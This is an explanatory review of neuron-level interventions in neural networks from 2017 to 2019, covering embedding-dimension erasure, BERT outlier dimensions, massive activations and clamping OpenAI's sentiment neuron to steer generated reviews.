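# Early neuron-level interventions in language and vision models, 2017 to 2019

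## What it means to switch a neuron off or fix its value

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by computing many intermediate numbers. Between 2017 and 2019, several research groups began to overwrite single intermediate numbers while a trained network was running and record how the output changed. Some set the number to zero to find out what the network could no longer do. Others held it at a chosen value, for example to make a model write more positive product reviews or to remove the trees from a computer-generated street scene. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) count one of these experiments, on the "sentiment neuron" of a review-writing model, among the origins of current methods for adjusting large language models while they run.

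The experiments covered word embeddings, language models, image classifiers, image generators and translation systems. These are built quite differently, and what counts as a neuron also varies among them.

### Neurons in different kinds of network

In a simple layer, each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the layer below and passes it through a fixed function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Training adjusts the weights, but after training only the activation changes from one input to another. In *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) define a neuron, also called a unit, broadly as the output of a single dimension from any component of a network. By their count, one layer block of BERT base, a widely used language model, has 768 neurons.

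A word embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word inside a network. The network stores these lists in a table with one row per word, and looks up the row whenever the word occurs. Each column of the table is a dimension, which counts as a neuron here. Switching a dimension off means that the rest of the network receives a zero in that position for every word.

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time. After each item, it computes a list of numbers called the hidden state from that item and the previous hidden state, so early items can affect much later predictions. *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei, 2015) gives the basic version as h_t = tanh(W·(x_t, h_{t−1})), where x_t is the current input, W holds the weights used at every step, and tanh maps each result to a value between −1 and 1.

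The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds a second list, the cell state c. Three gates, each a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at every step, regulate each cell:

c_t = f·c_{t−1} + i·g  and  h_t = o·tanh(c_t)

In an LSTM, the forget gate f sets how much of a cell's old value is kept, the input gate i sets how much of a new candidate value g is added, and the output gate o sets how much of the cell's value passes into the hidden state. When f stays near 1 and i near 0, the cell keeps its value over a long stretch of text. It therefore matters whether an experimenter overwrites the cell value or the hidden state. A new cell value carries over directly to the next step, scaled by f, while a new hidden-state value affects the next step only through the weights.

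In a convolutional network, a small filter slides over the image and produces a grid of numbers, one for each position, called a channel or feature map. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) examines a scene classifier whose fifth convolutional layer has 256 channels, each a 13 by 13 grid. Papers on convolutional networks usually treat a whole channel as one unit, so switching off "a unit" in that layer sets 169 numbers to zero. An experimenter can also overwrite only part of the grid, which corresponds to part of the image.

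A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of a generator that produces images and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real photographs. Developers train the two against each other, but only the generator matters here. It starts from a list of random numbers and computes a series of grids of channels, which generally get larger until the last one is the image itself. A channel in the generator may therefore help to create a tree in the image, whereas a classifier's channel may respond to a tree already in a photograph. Researchers had previously steered GANs by moving the random starting point in a chosen direction, as Ostermann and colleagues recount, but that changes the generator's input without intervening on its channels.

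An encoder-decoder translator has two networks. The encoder turns the source sentence into hidden states, and the decoder produces the translation word by word from those states and the words it has already produced. Changing a neuron in the encoder can therefore affect the translation only through the decoder.

### Ablation, clamping and steering

In all of these networks, the experimenter runs the network up to the chosen neuron, replaces its activation, and lets the network compute everything downstream using the new value. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a paper on language models, treats this as identical to an intervention in a formal causal model, which sets some nodes to chosen values and propagates the effects forwards.

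Ablation removes a neuron's influence, usually by setting its value to zero in these early experiments. Some of the papers call this erasure or masking. Later studies often use the neuron's average value instead because, as *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes, a zero can cause disruptions that do not occur when the model runs normally. Clamping holds the neuron at a chosen value whatever the input. Ablation to zero is formally a clamp at zero, and Sajjad and colleagues class both methods as ablation. But researchers ablate a neuron to find out what goes missing, and usually clamp one to make something appear.

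Steering is the practical use of such changes: altering activations in order to alter what a model generates. The usual method today adds to the activations and does not overwrite them. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) writes it as

h̃ = h + αv

where h is the whole hidden state at one layer and position, v is a direction (a list of numbers that fixes how much to change each neuron relative to the others) and α is the strength. A change to a single neuron is the special case in which v has one non-zero entry. Even then, adding and clamping are not the same. Suppose a neuron has the activation 0.2 on one sentence and −0.7 on another. Adding 1 gives 1.2 and 0.3, and the difference between the sentences survives. Clamping at 1 gives 1 and 1, and whatever that neuron carried about the sentence is gone.

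Overwriting a neuron's activation does not change the network's weights. Ostermann and colleagues distinguish fine-tuning, which changes a trained model's weights, from prompting, which changes its input, and steering, which changes its activations. Steering is easy to undo, because the network returns to its old behaviour as soon as the experimenter stops overwriting activations. In practice, the line between changing weights and changing activations is less sharp. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, switched neurons off by setting all their incoming weights to zero. Their small network had no biases (constants added to each neuron's sum of inputs), so the sums for these neurons were zero and the edit had exactly the same effect as zeroing their activations. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives a more general equivalence between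 weight updates and activation shifts, but it holds only to first order and may fail for large changes, such as clamping a neuron far from its usual value.

Meyes and colleagues ablated individual neurons in a network that recognized handwritten digits with 94.6 percent accuracy and had 20 neurons in its first hidden layer. Removing unit 12 from that layer lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, and the network could no longer recognize most of the 1s, 4s, 7s and 9s. Removing unit 6 lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points. Removing unit 19 lowered it by 11.6 points, with the damage concentrated on the digit 1. Removing unit 3 lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but improved recognition of the digit 5 by 5.7 points.

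Machine-learning papers also use "ablation study" to mean a check on whether a design choice was worth making. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a language model again without a set of extra training examples, and its test accuracy fell from 88.50 to 54.51 percent. That result justifies the extra examples but is no evidence about any neuron, since the second model is a different network with different weights. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) draws the same distinction and puts selectively disabling parts of a trained model in a separate, neuroscience-inspired category.

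### Why correlation is not enough

Researchers interfere with a network to find out which neurons contribute to its output. Inspection can show which neurons' activations correlate with the property of interest, but a neuron can match the output perfectly without contributing to it.

Take a network with one input x, two neurons and one output:

h1 = x,  h2 = x,  y = 3·h1 + 0·h2

Each neuron predicts y without error, as a third of its value, on every input there is. No amount of recorded data will separate them. With x = 2, interventions do so at once:

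| What the experimenter does | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Ablates h1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Ablates h2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Clamps h1 at 5 | 5 | 2 | 15 |
| Clamps h2 at 5 | 2 | 5 | 6 |

Geiger and colleagues give a slightly more complex example. Their network adds three numbers. One neuron holds the sum of the first two, a second holds the sum of all three, and a third holds the third number. For the input 2, 3, 4, the activations are 5, 9 and 4. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so only the second neuron affects the output. An observer who finds the 5 and the 4 might well conclude, wrongly, that the network first adds 2 and 3 and then adds 4 to the result.

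The standard correlational tool is the probe, a separate classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as the tense of a verb, from a network's activations. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares this to throwing block letters into a pond and recovering the word from the ripples. The decoding may succeed, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. The paper contrasts probing with an account of causation from the philosophy of science, on which X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. In the example above, h1 passes this test and h2 does not. The paper also lists three conditions that philosophers commonly require for an activation to represent something. The activation must carry the information, it must influence behaviour in a way that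 bears on the task, and it must be possible for the network to get the matter wrong. A probe tests only whether the activation carries the information.

Belinkov and Glass (2018) judged in their survey, *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, that most of the relevant work was still about correlation. They cite a 2017 study of ordinary translation systems by Vanmassenhove and colleagues, in which a classifier could read the tense from the encoder's sentence vectors about 90 percent of the time, although only 79 percent of the translations had the correct tense. The gap suggests that some information was present but unused. This evidence is indirect because nobody changed anything inside the system.

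In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) later directly compared the neurons that encode a grammatical attribute with the neurons the model uses for it. They worked mainly with a multilingual version of BERT and covered nine languages and 13 attributes. They ranked neurons by three methods, two of which relied on probes, then changed the top-ranked neurons and measured the effect on the model's predictions. The two groups of neurons overlapped but were not the same. A simple ranking by differences in average activation did not excel when judged by a probe's accuracy, but it identified the neurons the model used better than the probe-based rankings did.

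So probes are poor evidence of what a unit does, but they remain useful for finding units to test. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) recommends first finding units that respond strongly to a feature, then ablating or altering them. With single neurons, one could skip the first step and test them all. Testing every group would take far more trials, since a layer of 768 neurons contains 294,528 pairs alone.

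### Observed neurons and damaged brains

The best-known precedents stopped after the first step. Karpathy and colleagues trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the source code of the Linux kernel, then coloured the text by the value of one cell at a time. One cell started high at the beginning of each line and decayed with every character until the line break. Another switched on inside quotation marks and stayed on for passages of about 230 characters, even though training passed corrections back over at most 100. The pictures showed that training on ordinary text could produce such cells, which had been unclear until then. But nobody changed the cells' values, so the quotation cell could have been like h2, with some other part of the network responsible for closing the quotation.

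Zhou and colleagues' work on scene classifiers did include interventions, but on the input images rather than on neurons. They trained a network to sort photographs into 205 kinds of scene, without object labels, and asked online workers to describe what the images that most activated each unit had in common. Many units in the last convolutional stage were object detectors, including 15 for buildings, nine for people and six for lamps. To locate what a unit responded to, the researchers made about 5,000 copies of each image, each with a different small patch covered, and recorded how the activation changed. In a separate test, they deleted objects from images for as long as the classification stayed the same. The bed remained in 87 percent of the simplified bedroom images.

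The first test shows that the image affects the unit, and the second shows that the bed affects the classification. Neither shows that the classification depends on the unit, because the bed could affect the output by other paths. Zhou and colleagues found that the objects with many detectors tended to be those most informative about the scene (a correlation of 0.84). This makes it plausible that the network relies on the detectors, but one has to switch the unit off to find out whether the classification depends on it.

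Neuroscientists had long studied brains by disabling parts of them. In the 19th century the French physiologist Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' nervous systems and observed which abilities disappeared. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the reasoning behind such lesion studies: if damage to a region impairs some behaviour, the region presumably helps produce it. Such experiments are much easier in artificial networks, because the experimenter can remove exactly one neuron, test the damaged network on the same inputs as the intact one, and then put the neuron back. Researchers had damaged networks since the 1980s, but as Millière and Buckner explain, they commonly disabled nodes at random, to show that performance declines gradually as the damage grows. In the experiments of 2017 to 2019, researchers instead picked out particular neurons to find out what each one did.

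These interventions can test whether the network uses a neuron and whether someone can control the output through it. Both are true of h1 in the toy network, but one can be true without the other. Suppose the network also had a third neuron, h3, so that y = 3·h1 + 5·h3, and h3 were zero on every ordinary input. Ablating h3 would change nothing, because the network never uses it, but clamping it at 2 would raise every output by 10. The digit network does depend on unit 12, but an experimenter could not use that unit to suppress only the 4s, because doing so would also suppress most of the 1s, 7s and 9s.

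## Erasing single dimensions of word embeddings

Everything a language-processing network computes depends on its word embeddings. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) set one dimension at a time to zero in 50-dimensional embeddings. The embeddings came from word2vec and GloVe, two widely used methods that derive a word's numbers from the words that occur near it in a large collection of text.

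They trained small networks on these embeddings, with two hidden layers of 50 neurons each, for eight tasks. In three of the tasks, the network received a word and its neighbours in the sentence, and had to name the word's part of speech, recognize names of people and places, or mark where phrases begin and end. In the other five, it received a single word and had to give its prefix, suffix, sentiment, length or frequency.

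To score the damage, the researchers used the log-likelihood of the right label. Let S = −log P, where P is the probability that the network gives to the right label. S is 0 when the network is certain of the right label and grows as P falls. The importance of dimension d is then the average, over all examples, of

(S without d − S) / S

The paper's formula has the two terms of the numerator in the opposite order, which would make the scores for harmful erasures negative. The order used here matches the paper's discussion, in which those scores are positive. If erasing a dimension lowers P from 0.9 to 0.6, S rises from 0.105 to 0.511, and the score is (0.511 − 0.105) / 0.105, or about 3.85.

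Because the score is relative, it gives great weight to examples on which the network was nearly certain. A fall in the probability of the right answer from 0.99 to 0.90 scores about 9.5, although the network still answers correctly. A fall from 0.5 to 0.2 scores only 1.3, although it may well turn a right answer into a wrong one. Scores for harmful erasures also have no upper limit, while no score can fall below −1, so a few examples can dominate the average. The same asymmetry appears in the scores Li and colleagues obtained by erasing whole words from film reviews. In their best sentiment classifier, "masterpiece" scored 104, while the most negative scores, for words whose removal helped, were around −0.9. One such word was "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", from a very favourable review.

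With word2vec, each task depended on some dimensions more than others, and related tasks often depended on the same ones. Dimension 34 was important for both parts of speech and phrase boundaries, and dimensions 4 and 31 were important for names, prefixes and suffixes. With GloVe, dimension 31 dominated almost every task. When the researchers removed it and trained the networks again, dimension 26 became dominant. Importance spread over the remaining dimensions only after they had removed both.

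Both dimensions correlate linearly with word frequency, with an R² of 0.55 for dimension 31 and 0.27 for dimension 26. Frequency is a useful clue for a tagger because the most common English words are mostly articles, prepositions and pronouns. But it leaves almost half the variation in dimension 31 unexplained, so that dimension may carry other information as well.

Li and colleagues also erased neurons in the hidden layers. In the part-of-speech network, importance was lower and more evenly distributed among neurons in the higher layers. The network relied heavily on a few input dimensions but spread the information from them across many neurons, so erasing any one neuron did less harm.

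### What a network relies on and what a task needs

The networks that had to do without dimensions 31 and 26 from the start were about as accurate as the originals. They identified 91.4 percent of parts of speech correctly, against 91.2 percent before, and 95.9 percent of names, against 95.4. The largest loss on any classification task was 0.6 percentage points, for word length. Only the prediction of frequency itself clearly suffered: the mean squared error rose from 0.349 to 0.413. Even that was far below the 1.059 of the word2vec network, so the other 48 GloVe dimensions must still have carried a good deal of information about frequency. (Word2vec skips many occurrences of common words during training, which Li and colleagues suggest is why none of its dimensions tracks frequency strongly.)

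So a trained network can rely heavily on a dimension that its task does not need. In the earlier toy network, h1 and h2 both copy the input x, but only h1 affects the output. Retraining the network without h1 can produce y = 3·h2, which gives exactly the same outputs as the original, because the task needs only x and either neuron can supply it.

Erasing a dimension from a trained network tests whether that network relies on it, while erasing it before training tests whether the task can be learned from the remaining dimensions. The second result cannot refute the first, because retraining produces a different network.

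How a network is trained also affects which dimensions it relies on. Dropout switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step, so the network cannot depend on any one of them. With dropout, the influence of dimensions 31 and 26 fell sharply in most tasks, though they still stood out in frequency prediction. Part-of-speech accuracy with GloVe also fell, from 91.2 to 85.7 percent, while suffix recognition improved from 20.8 to 23.9 percent.

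### Word frequency in later work

A few weeks after the revised version of the erasure paper appeared in January 2017, Mu and Viswanath (2017) proposed deleting part of every embedding in *All-but-the-Top*. They subtracted the average of all word vectors from each one, then removed the directions along which the resulting vectors varied most. For a direction v of length 1, removal replaces a vector h with h − (h·v)v. If v has a 1 in position 31 and zeros elsewhere, this is the same as erasing dimension 31. Mu and Viswanath removed three directions from 300-dimensional word2vec vectors and two from GloVe vectors of the same size.

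The top directions again encoded word frequency to a large extent. Mu and Viswanath make no exception for word2vec, which is compatible with the earlier finding because a direction can combine small contributions from many dimensions. Removing these directions made the embeddings match human judgements of word similarity more closely. On one test with rare words, GloVe's score rose from 46.41 to 52.04. Mu and Viswanath call the gains consistent, and 13 of 14 comparisons improved, but GloVe's score on the oldest test set fell from 76.96 to 74.36. The researchers measured similarity by the angle between two word vectors, so no trained network could have come to rely on the missing directions.

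BERT, a later language model, is such a network. It is a Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. A Transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, then computes a hidden state for each token and revises it at every layer. At the end of each of its 12 layers, BERT base normalizes the state, multiplies each dimension by a learned scaling factor and adds a learned bias.

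In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found two dimensions, 308 and 381, where both of these weights were unusually far from the average in at least half the layers. They called these outlier dimensions and set both weights to zero throughout the model. This changes only 48 of about 110 million weights and has the same effect as setting the activations to zero.

BERT learns by guessing hidden words, and its loss is the average negative natural log of the probability it gives the right word. Removing the two outlier dimensions raised the loss from 2.30 to 4.53, meaning the typical probability of the right word fell from about 10 percent to about 1 percent. Removing two random dimensions raised it only to 2.31. Size alone does not seem to explain the damage. Setting an outlier dimension to zero changes its value much more than it would an ordinary dimension's, but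 disabling the same number of the largest scaling factors or the largest biases, wherever they occurred in the model, raised the loss only to 2.74 and 3.42 respectively.

Kovaleva and colleagues then ran both kinds of test on BERT. They fine-tuned the model for standard language tasks and removed the two dimensions either afterwards or beforehand. Four of the tasks show the range (the scores are accuracies or correlations, multiplied by 100):

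| Task | Full model | Removed after fine-tuning | Removed before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating how similar two sentences are | 88.8 | 44.7 | 87.2 |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 56.8 | 24.5 | 53.9 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 84.1 | 56.2 | 82.7 |
| Recognizing paraphrases | 87.2 | 78.6 | 86.1 |

Across all the tasks, removing the two outlier dimensions lowered scores by 8.6 to 44.1 points after fine-tuning, but by only 0.7 to 2.9 points before it. This is the GloVe result on a much larger scale. The fine-tuned models relied on the outlier dimensions, even though the tasks hardly required them. The comparison does not cover BERT's original task of guessing hidden words, because the researchers did not retrain it on that task without the two dimensions.

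Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, reproduced the damage caused by removing outlier dimensions and connected it to token frequency. The more common a token was in BERT's training text, the larger its values in the outlier dimensions tended to be. For dimension 381, this correlation peaked in layers 4 to 6, the same layers where removing the dimension did the most harm. For dimension 308, the correlation was strong in the early layers but removal did more harm in the late ones, so the correlation was a poor guide to where the model relied on the dimension.

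Puccetti and colleagues trained three smaller BERT models from scratch on different versions of the text to test whether frequency causes the outliers. In the model trained on ordinary text, removing the worst outlier lowered accuracy by 12.7 points at judging whether one sentence follows from another. In the second version, they replaced many common words with rare ones, and removing the worst outlier lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points. That supports a causal role for frequency, but the altered text also made the whole model about 3 points less accurate, which the researchers acknowledge could explain part of the difference. The result from the third version fits a frequency explanation less well. That text had roughly a tenth as many sentence-end markers, which are among the most frequent tokens, yet removing the model's one outlier lowered accuracy by 31.8 points. The researchers suggest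 that a model with only one outlier may depend on it more.

Outlier dimensions seem to have different effects in different models. BERT without its outliers predicted common tokens more often. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, found the opposite in most of the eight newer models they examined, all of which generate text from left to right. In the last layer of Pythia-12b, they identified 36 outlier dimensions out of 5,120. Zeroing these lowered the model's next-token accuracy from 43.0 to 34.3 percent and raised the number of different tokens it predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. When they instead zeroed all the other dimensions, the model predicted only 195 different tokens, mostly very common ones such as "the", and was right 4.7 percent of the time.

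The 36 dimensions thus give common words a nearly constant advantage, which the other dimensions have to outweigh whenever a rarer word fits better. Macocco and colleagues found this mechanism in five of the eight models. OPT-13b, by contrast, lost only 0.2 points without its outliers. Pythia favoured common words very early in training, before it had outlier dimensions that affected its accuracy, so a model can evidently favour common words by other means.

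### Massive activations

Outlier dimensions have extreme values on most inputs. Transformers also produce massive activations, which are extreme values that appear at only a few tokens. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) reports that they are 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical size in their layer. They can stay almost the same whatever the text, so they work more like a built-in constant than information about the input.

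Here the link with word frequency is weak. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) placed tokens from the vocabularies of seven models at the start of a text, and at least 98 percent of them produced massive activations. The same tokens rarely did so in later positions. A first token has no earlier tokens to draw on, so the early layers transform it in the same way in every text. This moves its hidden state towards a direction that one of the early layers amplifies enormously. Each later layer adds to the hidden state without replacing it, so the large values persist until layers near the end cancel them. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces their origin to one layer. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) narrow the trigger to a single dimension of the input to such a layer,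 which is fixed for each model. Massive activations appear when its value is high enough or, in some models, low enough.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether language models need very large activations by training models with 7 billion weights from scratch. Rearranging the normalization steps reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 92. The model predicted text just as well, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 10.0 instead of 10.1.

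Their purpose in models that have them is less clear. They often coincide with attention sinks, tokens that receive much of the model's attention regardless of their meaning. But the sinks remained in the altered model, and *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) also reports sinks in a model with much weaker massive activations. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the large values make a model's output less sensitive to small changes in its input. In its experiments, massive activations grew during training as the model became more resistant to deliberate disturbances of its token embeddings.

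## Fixing the sentiment neuron in a review-writing language model

In April 2017, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, three researchers at the AI company OpenAI, reported in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* that they had trained a language model on product reviews and found a neuron that tracked whether a review was favourable. When they fixed this neuron at one extreme, the model wrote praise, and when they fixed it at the other, it wrote complaints. They used the neuron to control what the model wrote, whereas Li and colleagues erased dimensions to find out what a network lost.

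### How a classifier exposed the neuron

The researchers did not set out to study single neurons. They wanted to know whether a network that learns only to predict text also comes to represent something as abstract as sentiment. Earlier models of this kind had done poorly on sentiment tests, and Radford and colleagues suspected the training text, since novels contain few opinions about consumer goods. They therefore used 82 million Amazon reviews from 1996 to 2014, about 38 billion bytes in all. (In English text, one byte is usually one character.)

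The model was a multiplicative LSTM, a variant in which the weights connecting one hidden state to the next depend on the current input. It had a single layer of 4,096 units. After each byte, it gave a probability for every possible next byte. It was trained without labels marking reviews as good or bad.

To test what the model had learned, the researchers ran a text through it and took the 4,096 cell values after the last byte, passed through tanh so that each lay between −1 and 1. They then trained a classifier on these numbers. The classifier gives each neuron j a weight w_j, adds up the weighted values and calls the text positive if the total is high enough. Training looks for the weights that minimize

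average of −log P + λ·Σ|w_j|

where P is the probability that the classifier gives to the right label. The last term is an L1 penalty, which charges for every weight in proportion to its size, with λ setting the price. A neuron that does not reduce the error by more than its weight costs ends up with a weight of exactly zero.

The penalty helped most when there were few labelled examples, which suggested that most of the neurons were irrelevant to sentiment. OpenAI's blog post *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) reports that the classifier used surprisingly few neurons. When the researchers inspected the weights, they found one neuron that was highly predictive of sentiment by itself.

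On IMDB, a collection of full-length film reviews, the sentiment neuron's final values fell into two clearly separated groups, one for favourable reviews and one for unfavourable ones. A threshold on this one neuron classified 92.30 percent of the test reviews correctly. A classifier with access to all 4,096 neurons reached 92.88 percent, and the best earlier system, designed for the task, reached 94.09 percent.

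A classifier using the full set of neurons scored 91.8 percent on the two-label version (positive or negative) of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which consists of single sentences from film reviews. The previous best, a combination of 30 models, scored 90.2 percent. According to OpenAI, the classifier needed only 232 labelled sentences to match that combination, whose models had learned from 6,920.

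The neuron's value changes as the model processes the text. OpenAI describes large shifts at words such as "best" and "horrendous" and at the ends of phrases. In a sentence about something that "got lost in the film", the value dropped after "lost" and dropped further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" expresses no opinion. The value is therefore closer to a running estimate of the text's current sentiment than to a rating of the whole review.

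### Holding the neuron at +1 or −1

A language model of this type writes by repeatedly predicting the next byte and choosing one at random according to the predicted probabilities. Radford and colleagues fixed the neuron's hidden-state value at 1 or −1 for all steps. Each step then runs as follows:

1. The network reads the latest byte and computes its 4,096 hidden-state values in the usual way.
2. The experimenter overwrites the sentiment neuron's value with +1 (or −1) and leaves the other 4,095 alone.
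3. The network computes the probabilities of the next byte from the altered state, and a random draw selects one.
4. This byte and the altered state become the input to the next step.

The clamped value affects the next byte directly through the output weights. It also enters the calculation of every other neuron at the next step, so its influence can spread through the hidden state as the review grows.

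Both settings are extreme, because an LSTM's hidden-state value is o·tanh(c), which can approach 1 or −1 but never reach either. Normally the neuron starts at zero and moves as opinions accumulate in the text, but the clamp puts it at the limit of its range from the first letter.

The published evidence is a table of ten short reviews, five for each setting. One generated with the neuron at +1 begins "Best hammock ever!", while one generated at −1 describes an empty package and "a waste of time and money". Three of the five negative samples also contain praise, such as "Great little item" and "Like the cover". Radford and colleagues acknowledge such mixtures and suggest they occur because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

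The paper gives no success rate, and it shows no reviews from the unclamped model or from the model with some other neuron clamped. The training reviews are mostly positive, so suppose the unclamped model writes a negative review one time in six. Five positive reviews in a row would then occur by chance about 40 percent of the time, so the five positive samples are almost no evidence that the clamp works. Five negative reviews in a row would occur by chance about once in 7,800 attempts. If the samples are random, as the paper states, the clamp very probably did make reviews more negative, but five samples give little information about how often it succeeds.

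OpenAI called the neuron "a direct dial" for sentiment. The samples cover only the two extremes, so they don't show whether a value of 0.3 would produce a mildly favourable review.

### Why one neuron tracked sentiment

Radford and colleagues say it is an open question why the model represented sentiment so cleanly, and offer two possible reasons. One is that sentiment is useful for predicting the text of a review. Once a customer has complained about a zip, for example, "disappointed" is more likely to follow than "delighted". Keeping track of sentiment would therefore improve the model's predictions, just as keeping track of open quotation marks improved those of Karpathy and colleagues' model.

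That explains why the model would represent sentiment somewhere, but not why a single neuron would be enough. Radford and colleagues suggest that the reason may be the LSTM's gates, which act on each cell separately, but they did not test this. Suppose a network has to remember sentiment and forget the topic. If each has its own cell, the forget gates can be 1 for the sentiment cell and 0 for the topic cell. Now suppose instead that two cells hold the values 3 and 1, and that sentiment is their sum and the topic is their difference. To keep the sum at 4 and bring the difference to 0, the network has to change both values to 2. The forget gates cannot do this alone, because multiplying 1 by a number between 0 and 1 cannot give 2. Other parts of the network could make that change, so the gates favour one concept per cell without requiring it.

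Sentiment neurons also appeared in other training runs. A revised version of *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, submitted to a 2018 conference, describes a second model that differed from the first only in how its weights were parameterized. Its best single neuron classified 92.42 percent of the IMDB reviews correctly. Two other groups trained models and also found a sentiment neuron, but with the opposite sign, so that high values went with negative reviews. Clamping such a neuron to produce a chosen sentiment therefore requires first checking its sign.

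### How much of the sentiment information it holds

From the small gap between 92.30 and 92.88 percent, Radford and colleagues inferred that almost all the sentiment information in the model sat in this one number. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested the claim with OpenAI's published weights. They trained classifiers on all the neurons, on the sentiment neuron alone, and on all the others without it. IMDB has long reviews, and the other three test sets have short ones. The table gives the percentage that each classifier labelled correctly:

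| Neurons available to the classifier | SST | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Leaving out the sentiment neuron lowered scores by at most 0.66 points and slightly raised the score on SST. The neuron alone scored within a point of the full set of neurons on IMDB, the data on which Radford and colleagues had based their claim, but about three points lower than the full set on the short texts.

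Donnelly and Roegiest then trained classifiers on 1,000 random groups of 100 neurons each. Most of these classifiers outperformed the sentiment neuron, whose score fell in the lower tail of their distribution. A few other individual neurons performed about as well as the sentiment neuron.

The result shows that information about sentiment is widespread among the neurons. It does not show that a typical neuron holds much of it, because the test compared one hundred neurons with one, and many weak clues can add up to a strong one. If one neuron classifies nearly as well as all of them together, it holds nearly everything a classifier can use. The original inference confused this with the claim that the other neurons hold nothing. Several neurons can hold the same information, as in the toy network from the beginning, where h1 and h2 each predicted the output perfectly.

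The L1 penalty made this mistake easy. Suppose two neurons carry the same signal, but one varies over twice the range of the other. The classifier needs twice the weight to get the same score from the weaker neuron, which doubles the penalty, so it uses only the stronger one. An L1-penalized classifier can thus single out a neuron because its signal is the strongest, even when other neurons carry the same signal.

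Donnelly and Roegiest's ablation result does not refute the steering result, because they never intervened in the language model. They removed the neuron's value from the input of a separate classifier, then retrained that classifier. Their experiment is closest to the GloVe experiment in which networks had to learn without dimensions 31 and 26. Steering depends on how the language model responds to the neuron, and a network can respond strongly to one neuron even if a hundred others carry the same information.

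The spread of information across neurons could still limit the clamp's effect. When the sentiment neuron is held at −1, the other neurons still respond to the text, including any favourable phrase the model has written. If they also affect the output, they would counteract the clamp. This might explain some of the praise in the negative samples, though nobody has tested it. Neither paper reported setting the neuron to zero in the running model and measuring how much worse the model predicts reviews.

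Donnelly and Roegiest also found that the model's final state depends heavily on the last few words. Adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test sentence lowered the accuracy of the classifier with all neurons from 91.76 to 52.17 percent, barely better than guessing. On the much longer IMDB reviews, adding one word did little harm, but adding ten lowered accuracy to 50.30 percent. When they averaged the cell values over the whole text, accuracy on the altered SST sentences was 89.13 percent. This sensitivity to the ending is a defect for classification but matters less for steering, because the next word of a review depends mainly on the mood at that point and the clamp holds the neuron's value constant.

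### A measured success rate

Reliable figures on clamping the sentiment neuron came from *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (Adelani, Mai and colleagues, 2019), which examined how easily an attacker could flood a shopping site with reviews of a chosen sentiment. The researchers used 1,000 real reviews from Amazon and 1,000 from Yelp, a site for reviews of local businesses, as starting texts for several language models. Each model wrote 20 new reviews from each starting text, making 20,000 fake reviews per model and site. A separate classifier, about 96 percent accurate on real reviews, then judged whether each fake had the same sentiment as its original.

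One of the models was a multiplicative LSTM with 4,096 units. Adelani and colleagues ran it both normally and with its sentiment neuron fixed at +1 or −1 to match the original. For comparison they also used the smallest version of GPT-2, an early Transformer, after further training on reviews. The table shows the percentage of fake reviews with the right sentiment, with standard errors:

| Model | Amazon | Yelp |
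|---|---|---|
| LSTM, unclamped | 63.2 ± 0.7 | 71.0 ± 1.3 |
| LSTM, sentiment neuron clamped | 70.7 ± 1.3 | 70.1 ± 1.2 |
| GPT-2, trained further on reviews | 67.0 ± 1.4 | 67.7 ± 1.2 |

The clamp raised the success rate on Amazon reviews by 7.5 points, far more than the standard errors would explain, but made no measurable difference on Yelp reviews. In both cases, about three in ten reviews still had the wrong sentiment. Classifier mistakes can hardly account for so many, although the classifier may make more mistakes on machine-written text than on real reviews.

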